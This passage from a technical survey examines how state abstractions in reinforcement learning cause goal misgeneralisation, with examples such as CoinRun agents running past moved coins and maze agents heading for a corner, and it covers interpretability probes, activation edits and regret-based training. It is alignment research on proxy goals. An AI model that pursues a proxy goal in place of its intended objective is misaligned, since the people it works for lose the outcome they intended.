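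They built the policy by going through every sequence that can occur when a run starts within three steps of the goal and counting how often each move was the best one after it, rather than by training an agent through trial and error. The policy looks up the latest sequence and picks moves in proportion to these counts. If the sequence is not in the list, it moves at random. This excludes type 2 errors, because the list covers everything training could have produced.

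The next runs started 50 steps from the goal. Sequences of one or two steps led to many more wrong moves than sequences of four, since they carry too little information about the goal's direction. Sequences longer than four steps also did worse. The policy made few mistakes when it found the sequence in its list, but longer sequences were often missing from the list, because a longer sequence fixes a position more precisely and the test positions were new. At other distances, the number of wrong moves grew with the distance to the goal, but no faster.

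In terms of the three routes, the lattice has many unseen states. Almost every position on a 50-step walk is new, and the merge gives it the move used at positions close to the goal. This does little harm because a given run of recent warm and cold signals calls for much the same move wherever the agent is.

### Small abstractions that help and small abstractions that hurt

Mustakim and Lehnert conclude that an agent must work with a small, finite set of classes to generalise to larger tasks, and suggest that limiting an agent's resources may help it more than enlarging its model. Maze experiments by Suau and colleagues seem to support the opposite view, since the agents failed after they stopped using variables.

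Suau and colleagues study what happens when an agent leaves its usual paths but nothing else changes. They call this out-of-trajectory generalisation, and Suau distinguishes it from adapting to new rewards, observations or transitions. Mustakim and Lehnert study the same kind of change, altering only where runs start.

A successor-weighted reduction with zero error satisfies the policy-Markov condition of Suau and colleagues, which requires equal rewards and equal class transitions among the merged states that one policy visits, for the actions it takes there. Such a reduction can therefore suffer from policy confounding. Mustakim and Lehnert's bound accounts for this by measuring the errors under the test visits. In the T-maze, classes that keep only the location have no error on the agent's two settled routes, but they have a large error when the ice pushes the agent onto the other route.

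In the sign chain, a second task from Mustakim and Lehnert, the agent sees a sign only once, at the start, as in the T-maze. The sign shows whether the goal lies to the left or the right, and every later observation is blank. Three classes solve the task, one for each sign and one for the goal. A policy with these classes still works when runs start farther away, while a policy that distinguishes every history falls to the level of random moves because the longer histories did not appear in training. Both this abstraction and those of the failing T-maze agents discard most of the history. The sign-chain abstraction drops the distance walked and keeps the sign, while the T-maze agents kept their location and dropped the signal they needed in the test runs.

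The result on the sign chain also depends on which runs training contained. Mustakim and Lehnert point out that an agent trained only on starts with one of the two signs would fail on the other, whatever state classes it used. For a similar reason, the same 25 classes sped up learning on one new lock in Lehnert and Littman's experiments and slowed it on another.

This evidence supports a narrower claim than the one Mustakim and Lehnert make. They chose their abstractions by hand, knowing the task, and they leave algorithms that learn abstractions to future work. A good small abstraction can generalise, but pressure towards few classes won't necessarily produce one. In the corridor with the coin always in cell 5, the smallest merge that loses nothing in training puts all live states into one class, and the agent always goes right.

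Designers can use the bound to tell a good small merge from a bad one only if they know which states the agent will visit in use. If they don't, they need classes that are valid in every state. Suau and colleagues argue that, in general, only a Markov representation lets an agent predict rewards and transitions when it leaves its usual paths, and they note that computing one is typically intractable.

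## Whether trained agents merge the states or only ignore the difference

The calculations so far assume that the agent's classes are known, but a trained neural network doesn't come with a list of them. It turns an image into numbers, layer by layer, and its last layer turns those numbers into action probabilities. When the agent walks past the coin, the network may have discarded the coin's position while processing the image, or it may still encode the position in some layer but not use it.

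### Three explanations for the same walk

The last layer is the output layer. The layers before it form the encoder, $\phi$, and the numbers they compute are the features. The states (3,5) and (3,1) differ only in the coin's place. A robot that goes right from both fits any of three descriptions:

- The encoder has merged the states, so $\phi(3,5)=\phi(3,1)$ and no output layer could treat them differently.
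- The features differ, but the output layer ignores the difference and gives both states the same action probabilities.
- The output layer uses the difference weakly, so the probabilities differ but the usual move is the same.

Weak use of the coin's position is easy to miss. Suppose that in every cell the robot goes right 98.2 per cent of the time when the coin is on the right and 95.3 per cent of the time when it is on the left. From cell 3, it then ends up in cell 1 about once in 3,000 runs with the coin on the right and once in 400 with the coin on the left. A designer who watched 100 runs with the coin on the left would have a 78 per cent chance of never seeing the robot collect the coin, and might conclude that the robot cannot see it.

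The repair depends on whether the agent merges the states or only ignores the difference. Undoing a merge requires changing the encoder, but if the features already differ, the designer can retrain only the output layer on runs with the coin on the left. An agent that uses the coin only weakly is also harder to predict, because the coin may affect its behavior more strongly in situations that nobody has tried.

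### The coin game, the mazes and the keys

Langosco and colleagues, who first demonstrated the failure, adapted their games from Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games that generates new levels. They used PPO to train agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, with only the screen image as input. In the coin game, CoinRun, reaching the coin gave a reward of 10 and ended the level. The coin was next to the right-hand wall in training and at a random reachable place in the tests.

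Langosco and colleagues trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels, and the effect was already large at 2 per cent of levels. To measure it, they counted how often an agent died or got stuck separately from how often it reached the end without the coin. Because an agent may run into the coin by accident, they also worked out how often an agent that could not see the coin would miss it. Even agents that had never met a randomly placed coin in training missed it less often than that. The coin had some effect on their actions, which fits weak use of the coin better than a complete merge of the states.

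The effect was small in *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up with the same training set-up. The standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels and the baseline agent in 55.50 per cent. This gap is at least twice its standard error only if each agent played about 1,500 levels or more. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

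In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues replicated the coin game and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20 per cent of each training level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere in the level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues later compared training methods while varying the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

In the first maze game, the agent had to reach a piece of cheese. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner in training, the agent went to that corner in the tests and ignored the cheese. Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese anywhere within a region around the corner, and the agent kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This is probably because an agent can head for the corner, look for the cheese only when it is close, and lose almost nothing if the cheese is near the corner.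 A coin that may lie anywhere in the level contradicts the proxy much more directly, even if this happens in only 2 per cent of levels.

Another maze had a yellow diagonal line as its goal. In tests, the agent chose a yellow gem over a red line in 89 per cent of 102 trials. Neither choice is wrong by the training reward. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) attributes the preference to the colour channel through which an agent happens to detect its goal. On a screen, yellow is a mixture of red and green light, so an agent that detects the goal through the green channel alone merges yellow with green. The evidence is correlational. An agent's choice between a green line and a red line predicted its choice between the yellow gem and the red line.

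In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape influenced agents' choices more than colour. They trained 108 agents to reach objects in mazes and then offered them 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes the agents had never seen. They gave each object a score, with a larger gap between two scores meaning a stronger preference. The scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in 89.73 per cent of held-out pairs. The agents' preferences were therefore mostly graded and consistent, but the tests measured only behaviour, not what the networks represented.

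In the last game, the agent was rewarded only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, while test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. It sometimes even tried to reach the key icons in its on-screen inventory.

This game shows that merging states need not hide an object from the agent. The agent had to see both keys and chests to earn any reward in training. But because keys were scarce, it never had more than it could use, so training did not require it to distinguish a needed key from a surplus one. The proxy also gave more frequent feedback than the reward, and Langosco and colleagues suggest this may have made the proxy easier to learn.

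### The actor and the critic

PPO trains an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. In these agents, both used features from the same encoder, each adding a few layers of its own, so one might expect them to have learned the same proxy.

Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of coin-game levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. Maps of the pixels that most affected the estimates highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin, though the coin may still have had some effect.

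Then they made the end wall permeable. The actor walked through it all 114 times it got there. In a typical run, the critic's value estimate was highest just before the wall and fell once the agent passed it. The actor had learned to move right, even though the critic had learned to assign high value to being at the wall.

Since the critic's estimate fell beyond the wall, the shared features must have distinguished positions before the wall from positions beyond it. The actor went right in both places, so it ignored a difference that the encoder kept. The same argument doesn't settle whether the encoder kept information about the coin, because neither output responded to it clearly.

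Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the two outputs need different information. The smallest representation that serves the actor merges states with the same best action, and the smallest that serves the critic merges states with the same value. In the corridor under the intended reward, the result depends on where the coin has been:

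| Coin in training | Classes the actor needs | Classes the critic needs |
|---|---|---|
| either side equally often | 2 (the coin's side) | 3 (distance to the coin) |
| always in cell 5 | 1 | 3 (the robot's cell) |

If the coin's position varies, the critic's classes group (4,5) with (2,1), although these states require opposite moves. An encoder shared by both outputs must then distinguish all six live states. If the coin stays in cell 5, neither output needs the coin's position.

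Garcin and colleagues compared agents whose actor and critic shared an encoder with agents that had two separate ones, on Procgen games. With separate encoders, the actor's features held 20 per cent less information about which training level the agent was in than the shared features did, and the critic's held 35 per cent more. The actor's features also held 23 per cent more information about which action led from one observation to the next, and the critic's held 48 per cent less. These measurements do not cover the coin, but they mean that a test on the critic's features is weak evidence about the actor's. In an agent with a shared encoder, the actor's own layers may also discard information that the encoder kept.

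### Tests that could decide

Researchers can tell the three explanations apart by examining or changing the inside of the network. Each test needs levels with moved coins, and the results should differ as follows:

| Test | The encoder merged the states | The policy ignores the difference | The policy uses it weakly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for the coin's position | no better than guessing | succeeds | succeeds |
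| Distance between features of matched states | zero | above zero | above zero |
| New output layer on the old encoder | cannot collect coins on both sides | usually can | usually can |
| Edit to the coin feature | no such feature exists | actions stay the same | action probabilities shift |

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's features while the network stays fixed. If the encoder has merged the coin positions exactly, no probe can beat guessing, which is right half the time if the coin is equally likely to be on either side. Better accuracy on new levels therefore rules out an exact merge, but it doesn't prove that the policy uses the coin's position. A linear probe's failure doesn't prove a merge, since the features may encode the position nonlinearly.

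A probe's result depends on which layer it reads. The image contains the coin, so a probe on an early layer will almost always succeed. Later layers can lose information about the image but cannot regain it, so the probe is most useful on the actor's last layer before the action probabilities.

Probes on an agent's features also need to be compared with probes on its raw observations. The preliminary experiments in *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* used an agent with about 5 million parameters that plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. Linear probes on the agent's features accurately predicted its next goals, such as the next item it would gather, but so did probes on the raw observations. Shifting the features in the directions the probes had found did not make the agent pursue other goals.

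**Distances between matched states.** One can draw the same level twice with the coin in different places and measure the distance between the two sets of features. The distance matters because a probe can read a difference that is too small to be useful. Suppose the features include a number $k$, which is $+\varepsilon$ when the coin is on the right and $-\varepsilon$ when it is on the left, and the output layer multiplies $k$ by a weight $w$. A probe can read the sign of $k$ however small $\varepsilon$ is. But each training step changes $w$ in proportion to $k$, so it changes $wk$ in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. If $\varepsilon$ is 10 times smaller, the output layer needs about 100 times as many steps to learn to use $k$.

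A distance of zero therefore proves a merge, and a tiny distance is a near-merge with much the same practical effect. One can judge whether a distance is tiny by comparing it with the distance between states that the policy treats differently. A large distance doesn't prove that the policy uses the difference, because $w$ may be zero.

One test is to freeze the encoder and train a new output layer on levels with moved coins. In the corridor where the coin is on either side equally often, a robot that merges the coin positions can earn at most 0.45, so a higher return would prove that the encoder distinguishes them. A return of 0.45 would suggest a merge, but the encoded difference could also be very small or in a form the output layer cannot use. If retraining the whole network succeeds where retraining the output layer failed, the encoder was the obstacle.

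The experiment with random coins in 2 per cent of levels was a different test, because that training shaped every layer from the start. The Craftax experiments come closer. Researchers fine-tuned copies of the agent on new rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, then copied the weights that had changed most into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to match the fine-tuned copies. Changing a small share of the weights can therefore redirect an agent, but the copied weights were not confined to the output layer.

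An agent that succeeds after retraining may still value the proxy. When Brown and Young trained agents on one goal and then on another, the agents still valued features of the first goal. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents also learned to value the new feature much less than they otherwise would have.

If researchers find a feature that follows the coin, they can change its value and see whether the agent's actions change. If the actions change, the feature affects the policy at the value the researchers chose, though the network may never produce that value itself. If they don't, the policy may ignore the feature, or other features may carry the same information.

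An edit may also work only in the setting where researchers developed it. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) studies a language model that operates web pages and sometimes hallucinates page elements. Pushing its activations along a direction found by a probe reduced these errors by up to 85 per cent, but made 7 per cent of valid choices wrong. Both the probe and the edit worked much less well when the researchers changed the format of the list of available actions. A direction found with the coin at the end of the level may similarly fail when the coin is elsewhere.

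### Evidence from inside the networks

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese. In its training mazes, the cheese lay in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. They tested it on 5,239 mazes in which the cheese lay outside that block and the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner split at some square, which they called the decision square.

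The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes. Three distances predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether it would do so: the distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The agent was less likely to reach the cheese when these distances were larger. The straight-line distance improved the prediction even after accounting for the number of steps, although only the steps affect the discounted reward. The policy therefore used the cheese's position, but not reliably.

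A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers. Mini and colleagues inspected them and found 11 whose high values followed the cheese around the maze. They replaced the values in these 11 channels with values from another maze and recorded whether the most probable move at the decision square changed. Over 200 mazes, the move changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

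A second measure gave weaker support. Averaged over all squares, replacing the 11 channels changed the action probabilities by 1.26 per cent with the cheese at a random place and by 0.88 per cent with the cheese in the same place. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the changes were 0.54 and 0.60 per cent. The cheese channels affected the actions more than the random channels did, and they depended on the cheese's position, but other aspects of the maze affected them too.

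When Mini and colleagues set one of the layer's 32,768 activations to 5.5, the agent often ignored the cheese and walked to the corresponding place in the maze. The edit worked less well for places far from the route to the corner. Moving the real cheese redirected the agent more effectively than editing all 11 channels, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese's position.

They also computed the difference between the layer's values with and without the cheese. Subtracting it made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, and the agent often behaved as if the cheese were invisible. Adding it had no effect on how often the agent chose the cheese. The network would have seemed to ignore this information if they had only tested addition.

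These results rule out a complete merge of cheese positions in this network. They fit weak use of cheese position, with an effect that depends on distance. But the merging model didn't predict a complete merge here, because the cheese moved around within its block during training and the agent needed to know where it was to collect it quickly.

The closest evidence for the coin game comes from Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*. They trained a network for about 2 billion steps on an earlier version of the game, in which the coin also lay at the end of each level. One of the features they identified in the network's third layer responded to coins, and coins contributed to the critic's estimate of the chance of success. A yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, raised that estimate from 95 to 98 per cent for one step because the network misidentified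 it as a coin. A network can therefore learn a feature for the coin even when the coin is always at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues found no clear effect of the coin on their critic, but they used another network, a shorter training run and a different version of the game.

Hilton and colleagues edited the agent's weights to blind it to buzzsaws, which raised the share of levels it failed because of a buzzsaw from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent. When they made the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent, it failed 32.20 per cent of levels that way. The edit therefore had only about 39 per cent of the effect of real blindness, so the network must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws. Hilton and colleagues did not edit the coin feature, but removing it might likewise leave the agent able to see the coin.

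Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also examined the internals of a maze-solving network. They found features for walls and pathways and observed the same bias towards the top right corner.

The merging model's prediction is clearest for the two networks whose cheese stayed in the corner, or within two squares of it, throughout training. Mini and colleagues report that these networks did not pursue cheese outside the top right five-by-five block, and excluded them from their comparison of networks. A merge would produce that behaviour, but so would ignoring a difference that the encoder keeps. Neither Mini and colleagues nor Langosco and colleagues trained a probe for the position of the cheese or coin, measured distances between matched states or retrained only the output layer, so the merging model remains untested for these agents.

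There is some reason to doubt that the agents merge the states exactly. In training, the cheese marked the corner, so a network might have learned to detect cheese because that made the corner easy to find. These networks are convolutional, so they apply the same detectors across the whole image, and a detector for cheese in the corner would probably respond to cheese elsewhere too.

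## Keeping apart the states the intended reward needs

When an agent has a choice of actions, no merge is harmless for every possible reward, so designers can't use a merge that is safe against every unforeseen shift. They can only make a merge safe for a chosen set of rewards, and researchers have proposed several ways to include the intended reward in that set.

### No merge suits every reward

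Suppose a merge puts two states, $x$ and $y$, into one class, and a reward function gives 1 for some action in $x$ and 0 for the same action in $y$. The class has a single number $g$ for that action. Since $|1-g|+|0-g|\ge 1$, $g$ is wrong by at least 1/2 in one of the two states.

A wrong number may cost the agent nothing, because the same action can still be best in both states. But some other reward always makes the merge costly. Pick two actions, $a$ and $b$. Let the reward be −1 for every action except $a$ in $x$, −1 for every action except $b$ in $y$, and 0 everywhere else. An agent that can tell the states apart never pays, so the best possible total is 0. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that any policy based on the classes has the same action probabilities in merged states. If $p$ is the probability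 of $a$ in the shared class, then

$$\text{loss from } x\ \ge\ 1-p\qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{loss from } y\ \ge\ p$$

The two losses add up to at least 1, so one of them is at least 1/2. The agent can't make up this loss later, because no reward is positive. The argument works for any transition probabilities. Memory doesn't help either, because the agent incurs the loss on its first move. If the merge relabels actions, we only need to choose $a$ and $b$ that translate into different actions of the merged process.

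To find the coarsest bisimulation that is safe for a given set of rewards, one can start partition refinement from blocks of states that every reward in the set treats alike. The result is a bisimulation for each of these rewards, and also for every weighted sum of them. In the corridor, the six live states then need the following numbers of classes:

| Candidate rewards | Classes with actions as they are | Classes after relabelling actions |
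|---|---|---|
| entering cell 5 | 3 | 3 |
| entering cell 5, entering cell 1 | 3 | 3 |
| reaching the coin | 6 | 3 |
| entering cell 5, reaching the coin | 6 | 6 |

Adding a candidate reward requires no extra states if it depends on the same variables as the others. But doubt about the goal can force the robot to keep more states separate. If the designers are sure that the reward is for the coin, the robot can merge mirror-image states. If they also consider a reward for entering cell 5, these states no longer match and all six must stay separate.

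Conversely, Vereecken and colleagues prove that if one abstraction permits a strictly better policy than a second, then the second merges some pair of states that the first keeps apart and can treat differently. Any return lost by using the second abstraction therefore comes from merging particular pairs of states.

### Training on the levels that expose the proxy

Designers can protect a distinction by training the agent where it matters. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do this with regret, which is the best possible return in a level minus the return that the agent gets. Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed distribution of levels. Their objective is the smallest expected regret against an adversary that chooses the distribution:

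$$\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\Lambda}\ G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

where $G(\pi;\Lambda)$ is the expected regret of policy $\pi$ on levels drawn from $\Lambda$. They prove that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum loses at most $\varepsilon$ of the intended return under every distribution of levels. This is because their agent sees the whole level, so some policy is optimal in all levels and has no regret anywhere. The minimum is therefore zero, and a policy within $\varepsilon$ of it has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ even on the levels that suit it least.

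If the agent doesn't see the whole level, a weaker version holds that allows for the regret no fixed policy can avoid. A corridor robot that merges the coin positions takes the same path wherever the coin is. Its average returns with the coin on the left and on the right therefore add up to at most 0.9, so its regret is at least 0.45 on at least one side. A robot that sees the coin can have zero regret on both.

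The adversary thus makes knowing the coin's position worth 0.45 per run, however rarely the designers' own levels put the coin on the left. A small penalty on information can make a robot drop a rare distinction under ordinary training, but it is not enough to make the robot drop this one.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this with PPO in three grid games modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues. They varied the share of distinguishing levels in the underlying training distribution and then measured the intended return on distinguishing levels only. The table gives the share that the agents needed when training simply sampled levels from that distribution:

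| Game | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| reach the cheese | reach the top left corner | cheese away from the corner | about 10 per cent |
| reach the cheese | reach the dish | cheese and dish apart | about 1 per cent |
| open chests | collect keys | 10 keys and 3 chests instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | about 10 per cent |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels but pursued the proxy on the distinguishing levels. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2 per cent was enough in the coin game, so the required share depends on the game.

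They used two existing algorithms for the adversary. Robust prioritised level replay keeps a store of the levels with the highest estimated regret. It alternates between sampling new levels to see whether they belong in the store and training the agent on the stored ones. ACCEL also makes random changes to stored levels, such as moving a wall. In the corner game, agents trained with either algorithm went to the cheese when 1 per cent of the underlying levels were distinguishing, and some did so at lower shares.

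The best possible return in a level is usually unknown, so the algorithm has to estimate regret, and the results depended on how it did so. When it computed the best return exactly by solving each maze, ACCEL was robust in all three games at every share above zero, down to 1 in 100,000. When it instead used the highest return the agent had achieved in the level, ACCEL did worse than plain sampling in the game with keys and chests, where an agent seldom does well on a distinguishing level by chance.

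In the corridor, a robot that always goes right earns nothing when the coin is on the left. If it has never found the coin there, its highest return so far is also zero. The estimated regret is then zero, although the true regret is 0.9, and the algorithm has no basis for keeping the level. The robot has to reach the left-hand coin at least once before the adversary can use it.

The adversary also needs distinguishing levels to choose from. When no training levels are distinguishing, replay alone cannot increase their share, and ACCEL succeeded only when its changes could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that designers can train the agent in distinguishing levels and that the reward there is correct. The second assumption is hard to meet, because designers often fail to anticipate unusual situations when they write the reward.

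For cases where no such level is available, they point to methods that detect an unfamiliar situation and let the agent ask an expert. An agent that has merged the coin positions could not use these methods, because the state (3,1) gives it the same input as (3,5), which it has seen many times.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that training on the levels where the agent's return is lowest can still produce a proxy goal if some levels have a low return even for the best policy. An adversary that prefers low returns would choose corridors without any coin, where the robot learns nothing. Selecting levels by regret avoids these corridors, since no policy can do better in them.

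### Learning several candidate rewards

An earlier attempt to recover the intended reward used no rewards from levels that distinguish it from the alternatives. *CoinRun*, a paper by the company Aligned AI, describes an agent that first trains with the coin always at the right-hand end, then explores 50 levels where the coin has been moved. The agent records images from its first 50 steps in each new level but gets no reward there. The company's proprietary algorithm, ACE, compares these images with the training data and produces two candidate reward functions that fit the training rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin.

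A human then looks at two images, each scoring highly under one of the rewards, and picks the one that matches the intended reward. The agent trains with the chosen reward for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 71.70 per cent of 50,000 test levels, 16.20 percentage points more than an agent that only moves right. The standard agent beat the same baseline by 3.63 points. In the level where the standard agent kept jumping against the end wall, this agent went back for the coin.

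A version without the human choice maximised the average of the two rewards and collected 65.42 per cent of the coins. In the corridor, when the coin is in cell 1 and the robot starts in cell 3, this average would not determine which way to go, because going left and going right are both worth 0.45.

The method adds candidate rewards until one depends on the coin, and it is then no longer safe to merge states that differ only in the coin's position. It needs unlabelled levels from after the shift, so it can't help with a shift that nobody has seen. It also needs an algorithm that proposes the right hypotheses, and since ACE is proprietary, readers cannot check how it found exactly these two. The company tested the method only on the coin game.

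### Merges built for a family of tasks

Designers can also keep the same training levels and change the condition for merging so that it covers many tasks. *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Abel et al., 2018) studies an agent that faces a series of tasks and defines PAC abstractions, which hold with respect to a distribution of tasks. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a type of guarantee in learning theory that may fail with a small probability.

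They combine this with transitive conditions, under which two states that match a third state also match each other. This need not hold when states are merged within a tolerance. The best transitive abstraction is efficient to compute, and according to Abel, requiring transitivity sacrifices a limited amount of compression. The combined abstractions preserve near-optimal behaviour, and in simple domains they reduced the experience agents needed. Abel and co-authors also found pathological cases in which abstraction made performance worse.

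Whether the abstraction keeps the coin's position depends on which tasks the distribution contains. Suppose the reward depends on the coin in 5 per cent of tasks. If the designers judge merges on a sample of 20 tasks, the chance that none involves the coin is $0.95^{20}$, or 36 per cent. With 60 tasks it is 5 per cent. Even if the designers know the distribution exactly, they can drop the coin's position and still meet a guarantee that is allowed to fail in 5 per cent of tasks.

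**Outcomes instead of rewards.** Vereecken and colleagues state their family of rewards explicitly. They describe each step by a list of outcomes, such as "the agent moved onto a green tile", and write the reward as a weighted sum of these:

$$r(s,a,s')=\sum_i w_i\,\sigma_i(s,a,s')$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the expected value of outcome $i$, and $w_i$ is its weight in the current task. Tasks in a family share the outcomes but can have different weights. Two states are outcome-equivalent if every sequence of actions leads to the same expected sequence of outcomes from both. This is the reward-predictive condition of Lehnert and colleagues with a list of outcomes in place of a single reward, so merging outcome-equivalent states preserves expected reward sequences for any weights.

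Suppose the outcomes in the corridor are "entered cell 5" and "reached the coin". The proxy reward gives them weights of 1 and 0, and the intended reward gives them weights of 0 and 1. The abstraction then keeps all six live states separate, even if the agent trains under the proxy weights. Vereecken and colleagues note that one can always add an outcome that has zero reward in the current task, and here adding "reached the coin" preserves the coin's position. If the designer lists only "entered cell 5", the abstraction merges the six states into three classes.

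The list of outcomes doesn't solve the problem of missing data. Vereecken and colleagues assume that the expected outcomes are known, but an agent that has to learn them while the coin stays in cell 5 never sees one outcome without the other.

Outcome equivalence also doesn't ensure that a good policy for one task will be good for another. Vereecken and colleagues give a counterexample with two tasks. In both, action $b$ gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, while action $a$ leads to a second choice. In the first task, either option then gives 1. In the second, one option gives 2 and the other gives 0, assigned at random. Every fixed sequence of actions has the same expected outcomes in both tasks, so the two starting states are equivalent. Always taking $b$ is optimal in the first task, but in the second an agent can get 2 every time by taking $a$ and seeing which option gives 2 before it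 chooses.

They therefore restrict their main theorem to tasks in which reacting to each new state gives no advantage over a plan fixed at the start, which include all deterministic processes. For two such tasks with the same weights, an optimal policy learned on the classes of one is also optimal in the other, wherever the two tasks share classes. The weights must match because a policy that a robot learned under the proxy weights doesn't become right when the intended weights replace them. The robot can reuse only the classes and has to learn a new policy.

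In *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Hansen-Estruch, Zhang and colleagues (2022) train agents to reach whatever goal they are given. Their abstraction, goal-conditioned bisimulation, captures analogies, so an agent can reuse a skill for a new goal. They prove that the learned representation is sufficient for reaching goals and for any later task whose reward depends only on the state, which seems to contradict the limit derived above.

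Consider a reward of 1 for being in state $x$ and 0 everywhere else. It depends only on the state, and a representation that merges $x$ with $y$ cannot express it. The claim can therefore hold for every such reward only if the representation keeps all states apart. Training on goals can achieve this if every state can be a goal, because "reach $x$" is itself a reward that separates $x$ from $y$. Any reward on a finite set of states is then a weighted sum of goals:

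$$R(s)=\sum_{g} R(g)\,\mathbb{1}[s=g]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[s=g]$ is 1 if $s$ is the goal $g$ and 0 otherwise. What the agent can still merge are pairs of states and goals. In a long corridor, standing in cell 30 with cell 32 as the goal calls for the same moves as standing in cell 50 with cell 52 as the goal. Merging these pairs saves experience, and the robot can still tell cell 30 from cell 50 when the goal is the same.

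If the goals are coarser than the states, the claim covers fewer rewards. For example, if each goal names only a cell for the robot to reach, no goal depends on the coin, so a bisimulation for all the goals may discard the coin's location. The representation then can't support a reward for standing where the coin lies, even though that reward depends only on the state.

The agent's experience also limits the goals, since a robot that has only seen the coin in cell 5 has no example of a goal with the coin in cell 1. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues showed that their representation generalised to new goals in simulated manipulation tasks. That result does not establish that the representation is sufficient for all rewards on states.

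### Representations learned without a reward

A representation that never uses a reward can't discard something because the training reward happens to ignore it. Bastankhah and colleagues, who tested deep bisimulation with a reward on one coordinate, learn their own representations from an agent's control over its environment. The agent has a set of skills, each a policy with a label $z$. It picks one, runs it from a state $s_0$, and ends up in a later state $S^+$. Empowerment measures how much the later state reveals about the chosen skill:

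$$\mathcal{E}(s_0)=\max_{p(z\mid s_0)} I(Z;S^+\mid s_0)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity gives about the other. It is high if the agent can reliably bring about many different results.

In practice, a network predicts the skill from the first and last states, and the representations are the inputs it needs to do this. The forward representation encodes the first state and groups together states that give the agent the same control over the future. The backward representation encodes the last state and groups together states that the agent reaches in the same ways.

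Bastankhah and colleagues divide each state into three parts. The agent can influence the first part. It can't influence the second, which nevertheless affects the first, as wind affects a boat. It can't influence the third either, and the third has no effect on the first. They call the first two parts control-relevant and prove several results about them:

- Some set of skills that maximises empowerment consists only of policies that ignore the irrelevant part.
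- Both representations ignore it as well, if the policies and representations retain no more information than they need and the irrelevant part can eventually reach any of its values from any other.
- In some environments, the two representations together still miss something control-relevant.
- The backward representation separates all control-relevant states if their changes are deterministic and, for any two of them, there is some state from which the agent can reach either in exactly $n$ steps. Here the agent maximises a version of empowerment that looks exactly $n$ steps ahead.

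When the last result applies, the representation is sufficient for every reward that depends only on the control-relevant part.

The connectivity condition is easy to violate. In the corridor, each move takes the robot from an odd-numbered cell to an even-numbered one or back, so there is no state from which it can reach both cell 3 and cell 4 in the same number of steps. Adding a third action, staying put, fixes this, because the robot can then get from cell 3 to any of the five cells in exactly two steps.

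The coin is a more serious problem. The robot can't move it, and it doesn't affect how the robot moves, so its position belongs to the irrelevant part. The intended reward depends on the coin, so the guarantee doesn't cover that reward. An ideal representation by this standard would drop the coin's position, as bisimulation does under the proxy reward.

Designers could make the coin control-relevant by letting the robot pick it up and recording in the state whether it has. The coin's place then affects something the robot controls. But the coin's starting place never changes during a run, so no state leads both to a state with the coin on the left and to one with the coin on the right. The connectivity condition therefore fails for exactly the pairs that the intended reward needs to distinguish. The representations might still separate them, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

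The three test environments were a maze with a moving point, a simulated four-legged robot and a kitchen seen through a camera, each with added noise. The learned representations varied about 1,000 times more with the control-relevant variables than with the noise. Agents that learned tasks using these frozen representations earned much more reward than agents that used the noisy observations. In the maze, a linear model recovered the point's two coordinates from the representation almost perfectly. As in the denoising tests of Luo and colleagues, ignoring the noise was right only because the task rewards didn't depend on it.

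### Variables that predict reward in every environment

Designers may have several versions of an environment that differ in incidental ways, such as camera angle or background colour. In *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020) use these differences to identify which variables to keep. In a block MDP, a hidden state determines the rewards and transitions, and each observation belongs to only one hidden state. The hidden states work the same way in every environment, but the rest of the observation may behave differently.

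They prove that it is enough to keep the causal ancestors of the reward, which are the variables that the reward depends on, the variables that affect those one step later, and so on backwards. Merging states that agree on all these variables gives a bisimulation in every environment of the family. For example, the reward for balancing a pole on a cart depends only on the cart's position and the pole's angle. To predict future rewards, an agent also needs their speeds, because the speeds determine the next position and angle.

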